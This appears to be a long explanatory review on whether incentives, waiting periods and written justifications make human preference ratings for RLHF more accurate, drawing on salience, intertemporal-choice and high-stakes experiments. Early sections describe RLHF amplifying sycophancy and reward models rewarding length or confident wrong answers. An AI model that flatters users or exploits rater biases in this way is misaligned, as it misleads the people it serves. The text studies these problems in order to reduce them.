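# Do incentives, delays and required justifications improve the quality of human preference ratings?

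## Preference ratings and the features that distort them

A preference rating is a person's judgment of which of two or more outputs is better, or of how good a single output is. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these ratings in bulk and train their models to produce answers that people rate highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), suits tasks that a program can't grade, such as writing a summary or giving advice. It depends on raters, who may be crowd workers, contractors or specialists. Raters make random errors, and many also share a bias towards answers that are long, confident or neatly laid out.

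Researchers in several fields have tried to make people's judgments more careful by paying a bonus for good ones, making people wait before they answer, or requiring written reasons. The term "deliberation aid" covers all three. An aid can make people work harder without making them more accurate, and it can reduce careless mistakes without changing the biases people share.

### One rating task

Suppose a user asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and takes two hours and 35 minutes. A rater sees two answers side by side and is asked which is more helpful. Answer A gives only the correct time, 12:15. Answer B has a heading, three bullet points on how to add hours and minutes, and a conclusion in bold type with the wrong time, 12:05. Anyone who does the sum can find the error, but a rater on her fortieth pair of the afternoon may still choose B.

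Real tasks look much like this. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how raters read, reproduces one in which the rater picks the more helpful of two short replies about flavourings for beef patties. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe a public French government website where visitors type any question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote. The site had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. They warn that some visitors may vote without reading both answers, and that length, confidence or emojis may win votes for an answer whose information is no better. They did not measure these effects.

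### From a click to a reward

Developers turn the clicks into a training signal by fitting a reward model, a second model that predicts which output people will prefer. It gives each answer a score r. The usual formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts a difference in scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

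The logistic function σ equals one half when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises above B's. Fitting adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match the choices people made. With plenty of data, the gap between two scores settles at the log-odds of the choice. If 70% of raters pick B in pairs like the train pair, B's score ends up ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, above A's. The labels do not record whether a rater chose a response for its correctness or its bold type, so both reasons affect the score in the same way. Raters who click at random do less harm than a bias that most raters share, because random clicks only move the split towards 50–50 and shrink the gap, while a shared bias can reverse the order of the scores.

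The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, which can enlarge the lean. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this training, which multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where β is how hard the developer optimises. If the starting model gives answers like B 20% of the time and B keeps its advantage of 0.85, the share of such answers rises to 37% at β = 1 and 76% at β = 3.

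They study sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They prove that, under light optimisation, sycophancy grows when agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, agreeing answers receive the higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer, averaged over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, are positive. Raters can prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs without meeting this condition, because a few pairs in which they overwhelmingly reject it can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer it.

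To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the others. The proofs assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and the test starts with finished reward models, so it does not trace the bias towards agreement back to particular raters. To connect the bias to raters, they rely on an earlier analysis, which found that answers matching the user's views were more likely to be preferred in existing preference data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) starts from the same analysis.

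Developers can try to correct the reward model afterwards, but they may overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined reward models whose training data developers had curated to remove a bias toward long answers, and found that some now preferred concise wrong answers to correct ones. This is one reason to ask whether the ratings themselves can be improved.

### Salience

A feature is salient if it stands out and draws attention, whether or not it is important. Attention can be bottom-up, as when bold type stands out in a grey paragraph, or deliberate, as when a person looks for something the task requires, such as an arrival time. Deliberation aids, such as incentives, delays and required justifications, are meant to strengthen deliberate attention. Salience distortion is the extra weight that a rating gives to a salient feature beyond what the feature contributes to quality. A numbered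 list may well make a recipe easier to follow, and a rater who prefers it for that reason is not making a mistake.

In 2012, the economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer gave the bottom-up side a formula in a theory of choice between gambles. As Loewenfeld and Zheng summarise it in *Salience or event-splitting?* (2024), a person compares the two gambles' payoffs in each state, or possible outcome of chance. A state is more salient when its two payoffs contrast more, and the same difference stands out less when both payoffs are large, so 0 against 10 is more salient than 100 against 110. The person ranks the states by salience, with k = 1 for the most salient, and replaces each state's probability p with a decision weight proportional to p × δ^k, where δ is between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the probabilities are undistorted, and the smaller δ is, the more relative weight the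 most salient states get.

Nielsen, Sebald and Sørensen (2021), in *Testing for salience effects in choices under risk*, ran an experiment where this theory predicts a change in bets and most rival theories predict none. Participants could bet up to 100 Danish kroner at a 60% chance of winning. In one version, each krone bet returned 1.1 after a win and 0.1 after a loss, while each krone held back returned 0.4. In the other, the three figures were 1.6, 0.6 and 0.9, and participants started with 50 kroner less, so any given bet led to the same final wealth in both versions and only the ratios between the returns differed. The loss is the more striking outcome in the first version (0.4 is four times 0.1, while 1.1 is 2.75 times 0.4), and the win is the more striking one in the second. With δ at an illustrative 0.8, the weight on winning rises from 0.55 to 0.65, while its probability stays at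 0.6. Participants bet 77% of the money in the first version and raised their bets by 18% in the second.

Loewenfeld and Zheng dispute another prediction of salience theory, that choices depend on which payoffs of the two gambles occur together. In earlier experiments that seemed to confirm it, changing the pairing of payoffs also changed the number of columns in the table that participants saw. Loewenfeld and Zheng let the columns vary for one group and controlled for them in another, and found that the supposed salience effect came largely from the columns. At the same total probability, people gave more weight to a payoff that appeared in two columns than to the same payoff in one, an effect called event-splitting. After controlling for it, Loewenfeld and Zheng found no consistent effect of pairing, and they doubt that salience theory describes risky choice at all.

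The Danish bets had two outcomes in every version, so event-splitting does not explain the results, though Nielsen and colleagues grant that some new variant of an older theory might. None of these experiments used text, and the parallel with preference ratings is fairly modest. In both settings, people's choices changed when the presentation changed but the substance did not.

### A model with two weights

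A small extension of the Bradley–Terry formula keeps quality and salience apart:

P(choose A) = σ(b × (quality of A − quality of B) + g × (salience of A − salience of B))

The weight b measures how strongly choices follow quality, and g measures the distortion. Any improvement a feature makes to an answer counts as quality, so g is zero for a rater who values lists only where they help. A reward model that fits these ratings perfectly scores each answer as b × quality + g × salience, and further training then rewards the distortion in the second term.

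The table shows the chance that a rater picks the better answer when it is better by one unit of quality. The numbers are invented. The worse answer stands out more by one unit in the first column of percentages, as in the train pair, and the better answer stands out more by one unit in the last column.

| Effect of the aid | b | g | Worse answer stands out | Neither stands out | Better answer stands out |
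|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 1 | 1.5 | 38% | 73% | 92% |
| Quality counts for more | 2 | 1.5 | 62% | 88% | 97% |
| Salience counts for less | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 82% |
| Both weights double | 2 | 3 | 27% | 88% | 99% |

Raising b improves accuracy everywhere because raters make fewer random mistakes about quality. Lowering g fixes the train pair, but it lowers accuracy by ten points where the showy answer is better, because salience no longer favors the right choice. An aid that lowers g could therefore look harmful in a dataset where the longer answers are mostly the better ones.

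If a bonus leads people to apply the same mixed standard with half as much noise, b and g both double, because logistic weights measure each influence relative to the noise. The ratio between them stays at 1.5, so raters become more consistent but remain just as biased. Their accuracy on the train pair falls from 38% to 27%. An experimenter who tested only pairs where neither answer stands out would see accuracy rise from 73% to 88% and could not tell this aid from one that raised b alone.

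### How strong the lean is

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) reported early evidence that raters perceived fewer factual errors in answers with an assertive tone. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), citing work from 2023, likewise warns that choosing between two answers tends to favour the assertive or rhetorically striking one. Newer experiments have measured the effects of several features, with mixed results.

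The largest shift comes from practising lawyers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had a language model write answers to legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers chose the better answer 66.9% of the time, but it was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. Twelve of them then returned to pairs they had already judged, in which the researchers had kept the excellent answer but replaced the weaker one with a new version longer than the excellent one. Over 300 such judgments, the excellent answer's share fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

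If length has an equally strong effect in both directions and nothing else changed, these two percentages imply logistic model terms of about 0.30 for quality and 0.56 for length. Yang and colleagues make the same assumption in a simpler additive model and associate about 66% of the original advantage above chance with length. With twelve lawyers, the estimate is imprecise, and the interval for the share not associated with length runs from 6% to 57%. In the original judgments, the lawyers were no surer of the longer answer when the gap in word count was wider, which is consistent with people noticing which answer is longer but paying little attention to how much longer it is. The experiment cannot show that the lawyers were wrong to care about length, because a longer legal answer may cover more of the law, and the new versions may have been better as well as longer.

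Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to change one feature at a time. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Raters compared the two rewrites, so traces of rewriting affected both. One example, on the benefits of exercise, pairs a plain sentence about blood pressure and body weight with one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". They also looked at 2,500 examples from a large collection of preference data, whose labels they treat as human choices. When only one answer was laid out as a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time.

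People preferred the longer, padded version in only 33.7% of the controlled pairs, while reward models preferred it in 60.1%. People preferred the jargon version in 20.9% of pairs, compared with 47.5% for reward models, and split about evenly on flattery. Structure was the only one of these features that people favored, and they preferred the structured version about as often as the reward models, which chose it in 89.5% of pairs.

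People seem to dislike extra length when it is only padding and nothing else differs between the answers. In ordinary preference data, longer answers usually also say more, and several features differ at once. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature made it easier to notice. If so, making a feature more noticeable can also count against it once a rater recognises it as filler. The conditions also favoured careful judgement. Each rater judged at most three pairs per feature, was paid $15 an hour, and had to write a justification, with a warning that the researchers would reject careless ones. Nobody judged the same pairs without having to write a justification, so the experiment cannot show how much this requirement helped.

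The preference for longer answers varies in size across other studies. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a consistent but modest tendency for the chosen answer to be the longer one. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compares judgments across languages, found that people preferred longer answers most often in Hindi, where they did so 85.6% of the time when judging relevance. Neither result separates the effect of length from the effect of the content that comes with it. I would not read any of these percentages as a general value of g, which has to be estimated for the particular raters and kind of answer being studied.

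### Three measures of a good rating

The most direct check is to mix in questions with an agreed correct rating, such as the train pair, and measure raters' accuracy on them. Such known-answer questions exist only where somebody has settled the answer, and raters who do well on arithmetic may still overrate a confident essay. If the better answer stands out in most of these questions, raters without any aid score well (92% in the table above), and the check doesn't detect the distortion.

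Consistency on repeats measures random error. A researcher shows the same pair again later, preferably with the answers in swapped positions, and counts how often the rater makes the same choice. The measure cannot detect bias, because a rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent.

To measure distortion, a researcher has to change an irrelevant feature on purpose and see whether the choice changes, as Yang's and Bharadwaj's teams did. In the model, this isolates g as long as the change really is irrelevant. The legal experiment shows that this is hard to guarantee for length, because extra words tend to bring extra content. Formatting is easier to vary on its own, though a list can still help the reader.

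Agreement among raters is easier to compute than any of these but a poor substitute for them. Yang and colleagues point out that raters who agree may have converged on surface cues only loosely related to quality. In the model, two independent raters without an aid make the same choice 53% of the time on pairs where the worse answer stands out. Doubling both weights raises agreement to 61% but lowers the share of correct choices from 38% to 27%. Because most of these choices are wrong, averaging more of them makes the wrong result more certain.

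### Overlooking the error, or not knowing it is there

One reason a rater might choose the long wrong answer is that she overlooks something she could have seen. In the train pair, she can check the answers by adding up the times in the question. If most distortion comes from such oversights, a delay gives her time to do the sum, a bonus gives her a motive, and having to justify her choice more or less forces her to do it. Accuracy should then rise on items that raters can check for themselves, and irrelevant features should influence their ratings less.

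A rater may also lack the knowledge to see the error. Suppose a user takes a daily low-dose aspirin for the heart and asks whether ibuprofen is fine for a headache. A short answer warns that ibuprofen can interfere with the aspirin's protective effect. A long one, with headings, wrongly explains that the two drugs do not affect each other. A rater who knows no pharmacology can study both for ten minutes and still not know which is right, and the long answer gives her more to cite if she has to justify her choice. Giving her a reference to consult would help, as would using a different rater.

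Shapira and colleagues make a similar distinction for sycophancy. A rater may like an answer for its supportive tone without sharing the user's mistaken belief, or she may hold that belief herself, in which case reading more closely only confirms it. They conjecture that the second problem is worst when the person who writes the question also rates the answers.

In the model, a rater who cannot perceive quality has a b of zero, which stays at zero when doubled, but her g can still be nonzero. If g is 0.5, she picks the showier answer 62% of the time when it leads by one unit of salience. If a bonus makes her apply her only cue more consistently, and g doubles, she picks that answer 73% of the time.

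## More time: snack choices at speed and waiting periods in Congo

More time could help a rater absorb more of each answer's content or make her less influenced by its formatting, but it may do neither if she has already made up her mind. Most research on the effect of time involves simpler choices, such as which snack to eat, when to do a dull job, and whether to take a small reward now or wait for a larger one.

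### Bright snacks at a glance

*Relative visual saliency differences induce sizable bias in consumer choice* (Milosavljevic, Navalpakkam and colleagues, 2011) compared how brightness and people's own tastes affected their choices of snacks. Seven people who had not eaten for three hours ranked 15 snacks from most to least favourite. Each then made 1,050 choices between two of them, shown on the left and right of a screen among other items, as on a crowded shelf. The researchers made one of the two stand out by dimming everything else to 65% of its normal brightness. The snacks stayed visible for 70, 100, 200, 300 or 500 milliseconds before a pattern covered them to stop further visual processing. Participants answered by looking towards the snack they wanted, and at the end they ate the snack they had chosen in one randomly drawn trial.

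Brightness carries no information about taste, so it provides a cleaner test of salience than the length of a legal answer does. The analysis was a logistic regression with the same form as the two-weight formula for ratings, with one coefficient for whether a person had ranked the left snack higher and another for whether that snack was brighter. Brightness had the larger coefficient below 200 milliseconds and preference had the larger one above that, though brightness still had a detectable effect at 500 milliseconds.

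Milosavljevic and colleagues report that brightness had over 200% more impact than a one-place step in the ranking at the shortest exposures, and that the figure was around 25% at the longest. The comparison with one place is unclear, because the regression they describe records only which snack ranked higher, not by how much. Whether preference is measured per place or only by which snack ranked higher, the weight of brightness relative to preference (g/b in the model) fell from well above one to well below it. Less noise alone would have raised both weights in proportion, so the extra milliseconds did more than reduce random error.

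With more time, brightness still swayed choices between snacks that people ranked close together. When the less-liked snack was the bright one and ranked fewer than seven places below the other, people picked it at least 40% of the time. When the gap was seven or more places, they picked their favourite over 70% of the time once they had 300 milliseconds. Formatting would presumably sway raters in a similar way when two answers are nearly equal in quality.

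Five people then did the task while keeping a running count, adding one when a cross on the screen turned green and subtracting one when it turned red. They saw the snacks for between 100 and 1,500 milliseconds. At 500 milliseconds, the effect of brightness was still over 200% stronger than that of a one-place step in preference. When the same five people answered by pressing a key, preference became the stronger influence only once the exposure reached 1,000 milliseconds, and brightness still mattered at 1,500.

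Samples of seven and five people are normal in vision research, where each person makes so many choices that individual estimates are precise. But such small samples provide little information about how much people differ, and the comparison of counting with not counting is between two small groups.

In a larger experiment from 2019, by contrast, neither distraction nor hurry detectably changed how much a food's brightness influenced people's choices. Dai, Cone and Moher, in *Perceptual salience influences food choices independently of health and taste preferences*, asked 226 online participants to choose between a healthy food and an unhealthy one that they had rated one point higher or lower for taste. On half of the trials, one of the two foods was much brighter than everything else. The researchers randomly assigned participants to choose with no added demands, while keeping a running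 count, or within 1.5 seconds. People chose the healthy food 57% of the time when it was the bright one, 51% when neither was, and 46% when the unhealthy food was.

The deadline did weaken the influence of taste. Without the deadline, people chose the healthy food 67% of the time when they had rated it tastier and 38% when they had not, a gap of 29 points. With the deadline, the figures were 60% and 41%, a gap of 19 points. In terms of the two weights, more time raised b and left g roughly unchanged. Extra time of that kind would make the train pair easier without making bold type less attractive.

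The two sets of results can both be right. In the earlier experiment, brightness outweighed preference mainly when people saw the snacks for less than a fifth of a second, whereas Dai and colleagues let people look until they answered. Their participants took 0.7 seconds on average even with a deadline, and only 1.5 seconds without one. A rater who reads both answers takes far longer than 1.5 seconds, but one who glances at the layout and clicks may not.

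### An hour between learning and choosing

In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2022) tested a much longer gap between learning about a choice and being able to make it. They hired 122 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, for a session of about three hours that paid $20. The job was to count the zeros in tables of zeros and ones, which took about a minute per table. Participants decided how to divide the tables between two one-hour work periods. They could do 40 tables in the first period or postpone them all to the second, when they would have to do 60, 50, 45 or 40, depending on the choice. They could also split the work between the periods at the same exchange rate. Each period lasted the full hour whatever people chose, so nobody could end the session sooner by working first.

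Four groups faced the same choices with different timing:

- The immediate group learned the options, chose and started work.
- The waiting group learned the options, had a free hour, then chose and started work.
- The commitment group learned the options and made a binding choice at once, then had a free hour before work began.
- The delayed-information group had a free hour first, then learned the options, chose and started work.

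The immediate group assigned an average of 30.4 tables to the first work period, and the waiting group assigned about five more. The immediate group put all the work first in 46% of its decisions, and the waiting group did so in 73%. The delayed-information group chose much like the immediate group, so a free hour changed people's choices only when they already knew what they would be choosing between.

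When postponing carried no penalty, the waiting group put almost four more tables first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Imas and colleagues read this as a hint that waiting made people better at weighing the options, and not just keener to get the work over with. This is weak evidence, because the effect without a penalty was not distinguishable from the effect with one.

### Why ordinary impatience does not explain it

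Economists usually describe impatience with a discount function, a rule for how much less a cost or benefit counts when it is further in the future. Under exponential discounting, a cost t hours from now counts δ^t times as much as the same cost now, with δ usually between 0 and 1. Under present bias, it counts β × δ^t times as much, where β is below 1, so everything in the future gets an additional reduction.

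In both the immediate and the waiting group, the first work period began right after the choice. In both groups, a table in the second period therefore has a weight of δ relative to one in the first under exponential discounting, and βδ under present bias. Both theories predict that the two groups would make the same choices, but the groups chose differently.

Present bias could explain the waiting group's patience only if people made up their minds during the free hour and stuck to their choice. Both work periods were still in the future then, with weights βδ and βδ², so β cancels when a person compares them. Someone who decided then would therefore choose more patiently than someone deciding at the last moment. The commitment group made a binding choice during that hour, yet it put only about 1.3 more tables into the first period than the immediate group did. If the waiting group had merely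 been keeping to an early plan, it could not have been more patient than the commitment group.

In their appendix, Imas and colleagues estimate how much weight each group gave a table in the second period relative to one in the first. The weights were 0.968 for the immediate group, 1.062 for the commitment group and 1.151 for the waiting group. Dividing 0.968 by 1.062 gives 0.91 for β, the measure of present bias. Dividing 0.968 by 1.151 gives 0.84, which measures the reduction that disappears after a wait. The waiting effect is larger than the present bias, but none of the weights differs significantly from 1.

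Their own explanation is that people picture future costs only vaguely and that thinking sharpens the picture. In the model they adapt, a person who forms one rough impression of a future cost shrinks it towards what she would expect in general. She counts only a fraction D of the difference:

D = 1 / (1 + variance of the error in her impression / variance of the costs she thinks possible)

If the two variances are equal, D is 0.5. If further thought halves the error variance, D rises to 0.67 and future effort counts for more in the choice. Random error in the impression therefore biases choices in one direction, and thinking reduces both the error and the bias. Thinking can help here because people completed two sample tables before they chose, so they know what counting zeros is like. A rater stuck on the aspirin question has no such experience.

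The researchers did not observe what the online participants did in the free hour, so they repeated the comparison between the immediate and waiting groups with 72 people in a laboratory. They banned phones and conversation but allowed films and reading. The waiting group put 4.2 (14%) more tables into the first period, and the share of decisions that put all the work first rose from 30% to 56%.

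Right after choosing, the laboratory participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and participants have to work out the price of the ball. The tempting answer is ten cents, and the right answer is five. The immediate group solved an average of 1.97 out of three such puzzles and the waiting group solved 2.00. The groups also showed no difference on a second set of four. Nobody had seen the puzzles before the wait. The waiting period seems to have helped people with the choice they had been able to think about, without making them more careful in general.

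### Flour coupons in Bukavu

The field experiment took place in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, at a small neighbourhood grocery in Bukavu where most of the participants shopped daily. Each of 258 customers received a coupon for cassava flour, a local staple. The coupon was worth one bag of about a kilogram on the first day it could be redeemed, and its value rose by one bag for each further day the customer kept it, up to five bags. One group could redeem the coupon on the day they received it, while the whole schedule started a day later for the other group.

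In the group with no wait, 25% redeemed their coupon at the first opportunity for a single bag instead of waiting for a larger amount, compared with 9% in the group that had to wait a day. Adjusting for access to food, distance from the shop, trust in others and attitude to risk did not shrink the difference. Imas and colleagues regard this as weaker evidence than the laboratory work because customers who could redeem at once were already in the shop, while everyone else had to come back and trust the shop to honour the coupon.

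Among customers who held out past the first day, those in the waiting group redeemed their coupons 0.73 days sooner than the others, mostly for four bags, while the others more often got all five. The researchers attribute this to selection, since people who resist flour they could take home immediately are probably more patient than average, and they also had a night to think it over. The waiting group did not end up with more flour overall. If those who held out in the no-wait group collected x bags on average, and each day adds one bag, the whole group averaged 0.25 + 0.75x. The waiting group averaged 0.09 + 0.91(x − 0.73), which is lower for every x up to five. Customers in the waiting group could also collect four bags on the same day after the coupon was issued that the others could collect five, so some may have been choosing a date more than an amount. The experiment supports only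 the conclusion that a day's wait makes people less likely to take the smallest reward.

### A longer wait and a rival explanation

Dai and Fishbach (2013), in *When waiting to choose increases patience*, found a larger effect and explained it without appealing to extra thinking. They offered 84 students a choice between $50 and $55 paid 20 days later, and two students drawn by lottery received the sum they chose. In one group the $50 was three days away, and 31% chose the $55. In a second group it was 30 days away, and 56% chose the $55. A third group heard about the rewards when the $50 was 30 days away but chose 27 days later, when it was three days away. By then their options were identical to the first group's, but 86% chose the $55.

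Dai and Fishbach propose that people who have waited justify the wait to themselves by valuing the reward more, which makes the better version seem worth a further delay. In a second experiment, with iPods and a 13-day wait, people who had waited were willing to pay $5.53 extra for the better model, compared with about $3.40 in the other groups. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. Participants also gave these valuations after choosing, so some may have been defending their choice.

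An experiment with chocolates is more telling. It made the wait seem longer without changing its actual length, by counting it from the last time people had eaten the brand. This made people more willing to wait for a larger box, but also more willing to pay for faster delivery of a single box. Greater liking for the chocolates explains both reactions, while a general increase in patience explains only the first.

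Imas and colleagues object that in a month people may also hear news, talk to friends or get used to waiting, all of which are less likely in an hour. Their design doesn't rule out the valuation account entirely, because the delayed-information group had no particular options to grow to like. If waiting mainly makes people value whatever they waited for more, a rater using a scale might score two answers higher after a day without having a better idea of which is correct.

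### Two seconds or ten

Having to wait before answering can make people less patient. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute latencies causally shape intertemporal decisions*, asked 126 students to make 300 choices between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later, such as 40 in seven days or 60 in 30 days. Students chose the larger sum 58.9% of the time with no time limit, 65.5% when they had to answer within two seconds, and 53.9% when they had to look at the options for ten seconds before answering. Ober (2024), in *Study*, a press account, gives rounded figures and mentions 353 students, the total for five experiments.

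To find out why, Chen and colleagues tracked each student's mouse movements and worked out when the cursor's path began to depend on the difference in money and when on the difference in delay. Time pressure increased the influence of whichever attribute a student processed first. Most students processed the money first and became more patient under pressure, while the minority who processed the delay first became less patient.

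The researchers explain this with a model in which a person chooses once the evidence for one option has built up to a threshold. An attribute adds evidence only after the person starts to process it. They estimated that people start processing money about a third of a second before delay, on average. If a student decides after 1.26 seconds, the average under pressure, the delays have influenced her for 74% of that time. Over ten seconds the figure would be 97%, and the head start would hardly matter. This calculation leaves out the time needed to move the mouse and assumes that she keeps weighing the options until the end. People may also lean towards one option before they process anything. A model with such a lean and no head start predicted new choices almost as well.

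Four more experiments tested the cause directly by showing one attribute before the other. In one, students saw either the sums or the delays alone for 1.5 seconds and could not answer until both were visible. They chose the larger, later sum 57.0% of the time when they saw the sums first, 52.8% when both appeared together and 48.1% when they saw the delays first. The other three experiments gave similar results.

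A rater probably notices headings and bold type before reading a sentence, so the same reasoning suggests that hurry would favour formatting. Hurry could have the opposite effect on a rater who starts by adding up the train times. This is only a guess, because nobody in these experiments judged text, but it gives a reason to expect that the same delay could help some raters and do nothing for others. Chen and colleagues similarly warn that waiting periods may push some people in the wrong direction, though their evidence comes from a ten-second delay, not from an hour or a day away from the options.

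### Patience is not accuracy

The choice between $50 in three days and $55 in 23 days has no correct answer, and someone with a bill due on Friday can reasonably take the $50. Patience is not a sign of careful thought, either. Chen's students were most patient when they had two seconds to choose, and *Amount and time exert independent influences on intertemporal choice*, an eye-tracking study, traces patience to a rapid process that prioritizes money over time.

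The counting job comes closer to having a right answer, since 40 tables for $20 is a better deal than 60, but a tired person may have good reason to rest first. In the snack experiments, a choice counted as correct if it matched the person's own earlier ranking. The train pair has a correct answer regardless of what anyone wants, so an aid that makes people more patient, or more consistent with their earlier tastes, might not help them work out when the train arrives.

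### Which delays a rating task could copy

The simplest change is to remove time pressure. A developer can drop deadlines and quotas, or pay by the hour so that raters earn nothing extra by rushing. This gives time to raters who want it but does little for those who would click quickly anyway. Chen's students took about two seconds per choice with no time limit.

A forced delay applies to every rater because the developer disables the buttons for some seconds, much as researchers have done in online reasoning tests. This guarantees time in front of the screen but not attention. After a ten-second delay, Chen's students answered in 1.2 seconds on average, and the researchers concluded that they had begun choosing before they could move the mouse. Ten seconds is plenty of time to compare two sums and two dates but very short for prose. Two 300-word answers take most people over two minutes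 to read, so a fixed ten-second delay would stop only raters who were barely reading. A more useful minimum would grow with the length of the answers. Telling people to slow down, as some trials have done with doctors, does not enforce any minimum.

A developer could also impose a waiting period on raters, but this is harder to adapt from the shopping experiment. A rater could see two answers on Monday and judge them on Tuesday. The results from the delayed-information group suggest that she would need to see the actual answers on Monday, because a day's wait before an unfamiliar batch would give her nothing specific to think about. But while a shopper can remember the terms of a flour coupon overnight, a rater will forget most of the wording of two long answers and perhaps remember mainly which one looked more thorough. She would have to reread them, so any improvement might come from the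 second reading rather than the delay. To separate these effects, an experimenter would need another group that rereads the answers immediately.

Raters also don't face the temptation that the customers in Bukavu did. Those customers wanted flour and could get it that day by redeeming their coupons at once. A rater gains nothing by preferring the longer answer, so waiting overnight would not reduce any craving. Imas and colleagues also leave open how long a waiting period has to be and whether it loses its effect with repeated use. Their shoppers each made one decision about one coupon, while a rater may judge forty pairs in an afternoon.

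## More money: very high stakes in Nairobi

Money might give raters a reason to think, which a forced delay does not. Economists have long suspected that many of the errors people make in laboratory experiments would disappear if more money were at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Biases* by recruiting 1,236 students from the University of Nairobi and offering about half of them more than a month's income for a correct answer to a short question.

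Each student first answered two questions of one type without a bonus. The researchers then announced a bonus for the next two questions, which were of another type. They picked one of these two at random and paid the bonus if the student had answered it correctly. The bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30, a standard amount for the laboratory) in some sessions and 13,000 shillings (about $130) in others. The median student earned 12,000 shillings a month and spent 10,000.

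Sessions were assigned the larger or smaller bonus at random, so the comparison between the two is fair. The unpaid questions always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the difference between unpaid and paid answers. Students seem to have believed the offer. The laboratory prohibits deceiving participants, and about two-thirds of the students later recalled the exact amount.

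### Four tempting mistakes

All the questions had a correct answer, and most people get them wrong in a predictable way. One example of each type shows how:

- **Cognitive Reflection Test.** Five nurses take five minutes to measure the blood pressure of five patients. How long would ten nurses take with ten patients? The tempting answer is ten minutes. The right answer is five, because each nurse still has one patient.
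- **Base-rate neglect**, or ignoring how rare something is. One per cent of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of those without. If a woman's result is positive, how likely is she to have cancer? The tempting answer is 80%, and the right one is about 8%.
- **Contingent thinking**, or working out what would follow from something unseen. Four cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other, show 3, 8, green and brown. Which ones would test the claim that every even card is green on the back? Many people turn over the 8 and the green card. They should turn over the 8 and the brown one, since an even number behind brown would disprove the claim and no number behind green could.
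- **Anchoring**, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Students derived a number from their phone number and year of birth, said whether light takes more or fewer minutes than that to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and then estimated the time. It takes about 43 minutes, and the usual mistake is to stay too close to the irrelevant number.

The base-rate and card questions also came in a more familiar form. The familiar base-rate question gave counts of women and a diagram instead of percentages. The familiar card question described a beer drinker, a soda drinker, a 16-year-old and a 25-year-old, and asked which of these customers a bar should check to enforce a drinking age of 18. The right choices are the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

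### More time, few extra right answers

The table gives the average time per question and the share of correct answers. The percentages come from rounded regression results, so some may be off by a percentage point.

| Question type | Seconds, no bonus | Seconds, standard bonus | Seconds, very high bonus | Correct, no bonus | Correct, standard bonus | Correct, very high bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
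| Cognitive Reflection Test | 159 | 157 | 213 | 34% | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, as percentages | 298 | 303 | 445 | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, as counts | 388 | 369 | 560 | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Cards, numbers and colours | 162 | 175 | 227 | 12% | 19% | 14% |
| Cards, drinking age | 106 | 106 | 135 | 53% | 59% | 62% |

Students took about as long with the standard bonus as with none. The very high bonus raised the average time per question, including the anchoring questions, by 72 seconds, or 39%, over the standard bonus. Accuracy clearly improved only on the Cognitive Reflection Test, where it rose by ten percentage points, though more than half of the answers were still wrong.

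The data rule out gains of more than about four points on the harder versions of the base-rate and card questions. For the familiar versions, the results are compatible with gains of up to 18 points on the base-rate question stated as counts and up to 14 on the drinking-age cards. Money may therefore help somewhat with questions that people find easy to picture, though Enke and colleagues call the evidence for this only mildly suggestive.

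They also asked 68 forecasters, who were experimental economists and Harvard students with some training in the field, to predict the results. On average, the forecasters expected accuracy to rise by a quarter between no bonus and the standard bonus, and by another quarter between the standard and very high bonuses. The forecasters were right that errors would persist, but they were too optimistic about every type of question.

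### Effort and method

Suppose a student thinks the answer to the mammogram question is 80% because the test detects 80% of cancers. If she has a reason to spend another two minutes on it, she can reread the question, find the 80% again and feel surer. She may instead subtract the 9.6% false positive rate from 80%, but the result, 70.4%, is still far too high. To get the right answer, she has to count the women who test positive. Out of 1,000 women, ten have cancer and eight of those test positive, but so do about 95 of the 990 women without cancer. So only eight of the 103 positive results, or about 8%, come from women with cancer. The arithmetic is short, but a student who doesn't know to do it can work hard on the wrong calculation.

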